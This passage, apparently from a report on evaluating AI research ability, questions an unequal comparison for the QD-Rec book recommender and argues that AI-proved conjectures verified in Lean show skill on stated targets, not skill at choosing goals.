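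All versions of QD-Rec beat two standard methods for choosing a varied list of books. But those methods had no ratings to use, while each version of QD-Rec could use up to 1,000, so much of the gap may come from having more information. A prospective test could give readers books they had not read, some with the generated reasons and some without, and ask them to rate the books afterwards. That would show whether the recommendations were good and whether the reasons had helped anyone choose.

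### Mathematical proofs as a comparison

Outside confirmation is much simpler in mathematics. In 2026, AI systems proved several conjectures that had been open for decades, and the proof checker Lean verified some of the proofs. Mathematicians already knew that the problems were unsolved and why they mattered. The record-breaking binary codes are a similar, smaller-scale example.

In both cases, people had stated the target beforehand, so no model had to judge what was worth finding. The results show how much AI systems can achieve with a clear goal and an exact check, but they are not evidence that a model can choose the goal. Such evidence would require a model to pick out a conjecture that no mathematician had posed, someone to prove it, and other mathematicians to use it in their own work.
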